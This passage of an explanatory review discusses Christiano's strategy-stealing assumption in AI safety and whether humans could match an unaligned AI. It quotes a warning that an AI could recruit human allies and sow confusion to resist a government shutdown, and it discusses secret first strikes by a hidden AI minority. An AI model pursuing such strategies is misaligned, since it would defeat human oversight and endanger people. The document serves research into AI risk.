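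Christiano, who again credits Dai, doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because humans have reasonable ways to cooperate before they agree on what they want. Ten groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the pool, which would leave each with the same expected share as before. They could also divide the proceeds fairly, or let members vote to overrule certain uses. These arrangements work best among people who have similar preferences or trust one another to behave decently. Dai replied that coordination could turn out to be hard. He mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, but was unsure who was right.

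In 2026 Christiano described how an AI could make that cooperation harder. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes his warning that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals". He predicted that if a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or technology company abusing AI. Such confusion would hinder more than joint ventures, because a majority that cannot agree on who its opponent is will also struggle to simply stop a minority, which was Christiano's alternative to copying it.

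### Caring about other things

People do not put everything they have into influencing the distant future. Suppose unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in long-run influence, while humans have 99% and invest a tenth of that. Humans then invest 9.9% of the world's resources, and the AI's share of all investment is 1/10.9, or about 9%. Christiano rounds this to 10%.

He treats this as a one-time advantage. As the simplest approximation, he suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. The humans then start with 9.9 units to the AI's 1 and can copy its strategies as before. The majority might even win back some of what it lost, for instance by taxing savers.

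This correction is harder to make when people also care about how they gain resources. An AI without scruples might use methods that humans refuse to use. If people's scruples are strong, Christiano says, the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Dai's example is an AI whose best way to gain resources involves running huge numbers of computations that suffer. The AI might even choose such a method because humans would not copy it, though Christiano was not sure this is possible. He expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, which would make the quantitative effect small, but he isn't confident.

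Dai thought the idea of a one-time advantage was "too glib". If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, then spending nine tenths of their resources on the present is a mistake that could lose much of the universe's potential value. An aligned AI that defers to its users would help them make that mistake. Dai also doubted that the loss would happen only once, since people's values can be inconsistent over time.

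Christiano replied that he does worry about people who neither understand nor care about the long-run future, and about AI giving them new ways to mess it up. He was particularly concerned that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Doing so is worse than staying out of the competition, because it gives the unaligned side more resources. He conceded that this failure probably belonged in the post. It could happen even after researchers had learned how to align AI, if many people still chose to build unaligned AI.

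## Whether the assumption is close enough to true

At the end of his post, Christiano concedes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation that people can act as if it were true and then think about the risk from each way it might fail. He hopes technical solutions or coordination could deal with those failures, and he expects a large majority to be able to stop a minority outright.

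Most readers who answered a poll on the post's page are more doubtful. The 23 respondents estimated how likely it is that the assumption is good enough to act on. Their answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. Finnveden, who grouped the failures by cause, chose 21%, and Turner chose 45%. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll is a poor guide to what researchers in general think.

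Errors in the assumption matter much more if they compound. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes an investor with $100 who accidentally gives $50 to a rival firm. The investor doubles their money every year and the rival triples its money, so after ten years the rival has 98% of the total. If the rival had started with only 1% of the money, it would still have more than half in the twelfth year. Even if it started with 1% and its yearly growth factor were just 1% higher than the investor's, it would have more than half in about 460 years. A one-time advantage, such as the AI's higher rate of saving in Christiano's example, is much less serious because it doesn't keep growing.

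### The two sides

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends the assumption on the condition that people have almost completely solved alignment. He thinks the contest is then mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, because they want long-run resources. He allows for a few exceptions, and accepts that matching an unaligned AI could be unpleasant, since people might have to live in sealed bunkers and cut themselves off from outside ideas.

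*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a reason to expect that humans can copy the important strategies. If an AI takes 10% of humanity's power and only uses it to make paperclips, humans lose only that 10%. To take the rest, the AI needs strategies that increase its power, and power is useful for almost any goal, including human ones. One exception is killing all humans, which could increase the AI's power but not humanity's. The post suggests that humans could copy the way the AI comes up with such plans, even if they couldn't copy the plans themselves.

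Others use the assumption as a baseline, asking why it fails in a particular case and how much the failure matters. It doesn't have to be true to be useful for this. Hubinger nominated Christiano's post for a review of the year's best work on similar grounds, writing that the failures "shed real light on the problems that we need to solve".

The critics accept most of Christiano's list but reject his conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the post as even-handed but said it had persuaded him that the assumption is mostly false. He expects an unaligned AI to have enough advantages to do better than its resources would suggest, even in near-ideal conditions. The events of 2020 also made him doubt that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

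Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was blunter in a comment under *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021). He would have kept the details of Christiano's post but concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth people's time. Of the failures on the list, he stressed human fragility and poor coordination. He also thought aligned AI might be less capable because it acts cautiously and waits for human approval.

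Part of this disagreement is about how to combine the failures. Christiano considers them one at a time and finds most tolerable, but small handicaps accumulate if they all hurt the same side. Ten handicaps of 5% each would leave humans about 40% less effective. Humans' net disadvantage would be smaller if some of the handicaps hurt the AI instead, as its dependence on complicated machinery might.

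### Is the total fixed?

Dai finds it strange that the assumption is so influential among people who work on AI safety, when the world is obviously not a unit-sum game. He illustrates the problem with a game between two players, A and B, who value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, but B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. The game can be solved by working backwards.

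1. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B would press.
2. A therefore knows that passing leads to B pressing, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
3. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders.

B wins without pressing the button because A cares more about avoiding the outcome in which both lose, even though both players have the same moves and A goes first. Greenblatt expects negotiation to be fairly easy given the values he thinks the parties will have. Dai answers that negotiation is easy in this game too. The more cautious player still gets the worse deal, although nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted.

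The result depends on how much A minds losing to B. A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, which is 60% of the value of A's own victory. That could describe two groups of people who both want a decent future, but it poorly describes humans facing an AI that wants only paperclips, because they would value its victory at close to zero. In that case A would press the button, accepting a 40% risk of losing everything to avoid a certain defeat, so caution would no longer make A surrender even though the game is still not unit-sum.

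Dai's other example is about settling space. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some amount, c, of what it already has, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burn. A's final holdings are therefore

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

Setting the derivative with respect to c_A to zero gives c_B = (c_A + c_B)². The players are in the same position, so both burn the same amount c. The equation becomes c = 4c², so c = 0.25. Each player burns half of its original holdings, wins half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If both had agreed to burn only a token amount, each would have had almost 1.

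Dai's galaxy game wastes a quarter of the two galaxies but leaves the players with equal shares. In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguished wasteful races from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. In a wasteful race, everyone does worse than they could have, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. Strategy-stealing fails when good values are at a disadvantage, which can happen without any waste. Dai's game shows that the total isn't fixed, but it is a wasteful race because neither player gains on the other.

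The equal result depends on the equal start. Suppose A owns 99% of the first galaxy and B owns 1%. If B burns its entire 0.01, A's best reply is to burn 0.09. B then wins a tenth of the second galaxy, and its share of what remains rises from 1% to about 5%. A could hold B to 1% by burning everything too, but would end up with 0.99 galaxies instead of 1.80. A majority in this position can keep its share but prefers not to, because it has more to lose from the race than the minority does.

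Greenblatt doubts that a real race would use up so much of the available resources. His best guess is that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so using more would gain almost nothing. The Sun gives off enough energy in one second to accelerate roughly 700 million one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, ignoring losses and the energy needed to slow down at the other end. Greenblatt says he isn't very confident and hasn't looked into the question seriously.

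Near the speed of light, small gains in speed take a lot of energy. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to reach 99.9% of light speed as to reach 99%, and it ends up less than 1% faster. Rivals might use vast amounts of energy for a small lead, or they might stop at some point because the lead isn't worth it. Dai agreed that more speed probably stops being worth the energy eventually, but thought a side could still gain by sending more ships, including warships. If ships can only cross a limited distance at a time, and colonists can quickly turn stars into usable energy, there would always be new targets within reach and new reasons to use more energy.

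Dai has two further arguments that don't depend on the difficulty of travel. First, a war could destroy part of what the sides are fighting over, and even the possibility of this allows the threats on Christiano's list. Second, value might grow more than proportionally with resources, because very large black holes may let their owners do more with each unit of energy. Two owners with half the universe each would then get less total value than a single owner of all of it.

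The physical part of this dispute could be settled fairly definitely by estimating how much more territory a side gains by doubling the resources it commits, at realistic distances and with an opponent shooting back. If the gain soon falls to almost nothing, Greenblatt is roughly right about the race. That would leave the question of threats and war, whose outcome depends on how much each side would mind the other's victory and whether it believes the other would carry out its threats.

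### Can a hidden minority strike first?

One commenter objected with a story about a duel between two cowboys. The slower one plans to steal the faster one's strategy, but that strategy is to shoot first, and he is shot before he can draw. The result is the same if the cowboys are equally fast, because the one who waits to copy is too late. The commenter thought that with present technology, a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else.

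Another commenter replied, much as Christiano had to Dai, that the argument is not about copying an opponent's moves. If one side has a good strategy, the other side has one too. In a duel between equals, either cowboy could have fired first.

This corrects the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Humans may have an equally good strategy in principle, such as destroying the hostile AI before it acts, but they can use it only if they know the AI exists and where it is. Both players in Hex can see the whole board, and in Taylor's games nobody can remove another player before that player has chosen. A small group can prepare in secret, which 99% of the world cannot do. Christiano's reserve argument has the same weakness, since the majority must notice a minority before stopping it.

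*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* also lists concealment as one of two obstacles to copying a strategy. Investment firms keep their methods secret, so a rival may never learn what to copy. The other obstacle is that a rival may know the method but be unable to carry it out. A person who knows that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches huge numbers of possible moves still can't play that way. Enough detail can overcome this, since a firm with a competitor's source code and data doesn't need engineers as good as the competitor's. The post therefore presents research into how AI systems work internally as a way for humans to learn strategies they could use themselves.

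Humans don't need to find an attacker to defend themselves. They can screen for new diseases, keep track of large computing sites and store food. But defence is often a different task from attack, so two sides that are equally good at one may not be equally good at the other. Preventing every lethal pandemic, for example, takes different skills from causing one.

Software is probably the easiest place to compare attack and defense. An AI that finds security flaws helps both sides, but defenders must then write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still exposed. The number of flaws AI has found is therefore not enough to show which side it helps more. It is more useful to know how many flaws stay open, for how long, and what share attackers exploit. Historically that share has been small, so successful attacks need not grow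 as fast as the backlog of known flaws. Defenders also have some options that attackers lack. For example, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved mathematically that it is free of whole classes of flaws.

These comparisons only partly apply to an attack on humanity. A company can restore its files from a backup and patch the flaw the next day, but deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be reversed. The share of flaws that criminals exploit also reflects thousands of routine attacks, most of them for money, so it is weak evidence about an opponent that stays hidden, saves its best methods and needs to succeed only once.

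Realistic exercises would give better evidence. A team with 1% of the defenders' resources could secretly prepare an attack while the defenders try to detect it without knowing when or how it will come. Organisers could run the exercise on isolated computer networks, and could test disease surveillance using harmless substitutes for pathogens. If defenders usually found the team well before it was ready, the duel would be misleading. If they usually didn't, a majority of resources would give little protection, whatever strategies it made possible in theory.

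### Do some values win because of what they are?

Carlsmith thinks strategy-stealing may fail even if alignment is easy and everyone can see everyone else. He starts from the case where it works best, a contest between a utilitarian and an AI that maximizes paperclips. Both gather resources the same way, so neither has an advantage.

His hardest case is an opponent with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might reach a new galaxy and burn all of it to arrive at the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both refuse, because they want something from the galaxy and would destroy it by copying the locusts. If the extra speed wins territory, the locusts' advantage compounds at every step.

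Bargaining with locusts doesn't help, because they want the waste itself. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker could both gain by agreeing to travel more slowly and waste less, but locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. Bargaining also doesn't help in an arms race with locusts, because they like building weapons, while most opponents would rather spend less on weapons if their rivals did too.

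Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he is free to choose whichever values would cause the most trouble. The important question is whether competitors with such values will actually appear. Nobody needs to claim that no possible set of values has an advantage over ours, which would be astonishing. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. Carlsmith's reply to this kind of hope is that such values could arise without anyone designing them. Agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake may do slightly better than agents that want them as a means to something else, and competition would then favour each small step in that direction.

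He also mentions milder asymmetries that don't depend on locusts. One is the lack of scruples that Christiano discussed. Another is not caring whether one's values change, which frees up the resources that would go into preserving them. The success of liberal societies provides only about a century of evidence, which is weak reassurance if technology makes very different political systems possible.

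A commenter on the talk disagreed about how dangerous locusts are. They guessed that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, which would let other civilisations hold what they have settled. If the outcome is nearly all or nothing, leaving locusts entirely alone would then lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often tell him confidently that defence wins in space, and that their confidence surprises him.

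The same commenter thought two other dangers might be about as serious. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical drop of a region of space to a lower energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If vacuum decay can be triggered, an agent with very few resources could do it, and preventing it would require policing everywhere. Greenblatt also gives vacuum decay as an exception to his view that the contest is mostly unit-sum. The other danger is a rush to launch probes early, which would put anyone who wanted to think first at a disadvantage.

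If copying fails, humans are left with Christiano's alternative, which is to stop the minority. According to Carlsmith, someone would then have to forbid the creation of locust-like agents, or limit how fast anyone may reproduce, settle space, develop technology or build weapons. They would need to foresee threats far in advance and keep control for a very long time. Carlsmith fears that people who argue for such control imagine the best version of it and then get a worse one. It could turn totalitarian, or protect those already in power from every newcomer and end discovery and experiment. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

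He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and concludes that the best futures require restricting it substantially, despite the risks.

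Better physics would settle part of this, since locusts are much less dangerous if burning a galaxy brings no useful speed or if a settled galaxy is easy to defend. Experiments could test whether competition produces such values. Researchers could let populations of AI agents compete for computing power over many generations, copying the successful ones with small changes, and then offer the survivors resources useful only for further growth. If most of them gave up their original goals to get more, Carlsmith's worry about gradual selection would look well founded. The political question is harder to test in advance, because a restriction on competition that works for fifty years may fail or become oppressive in the next fifty.
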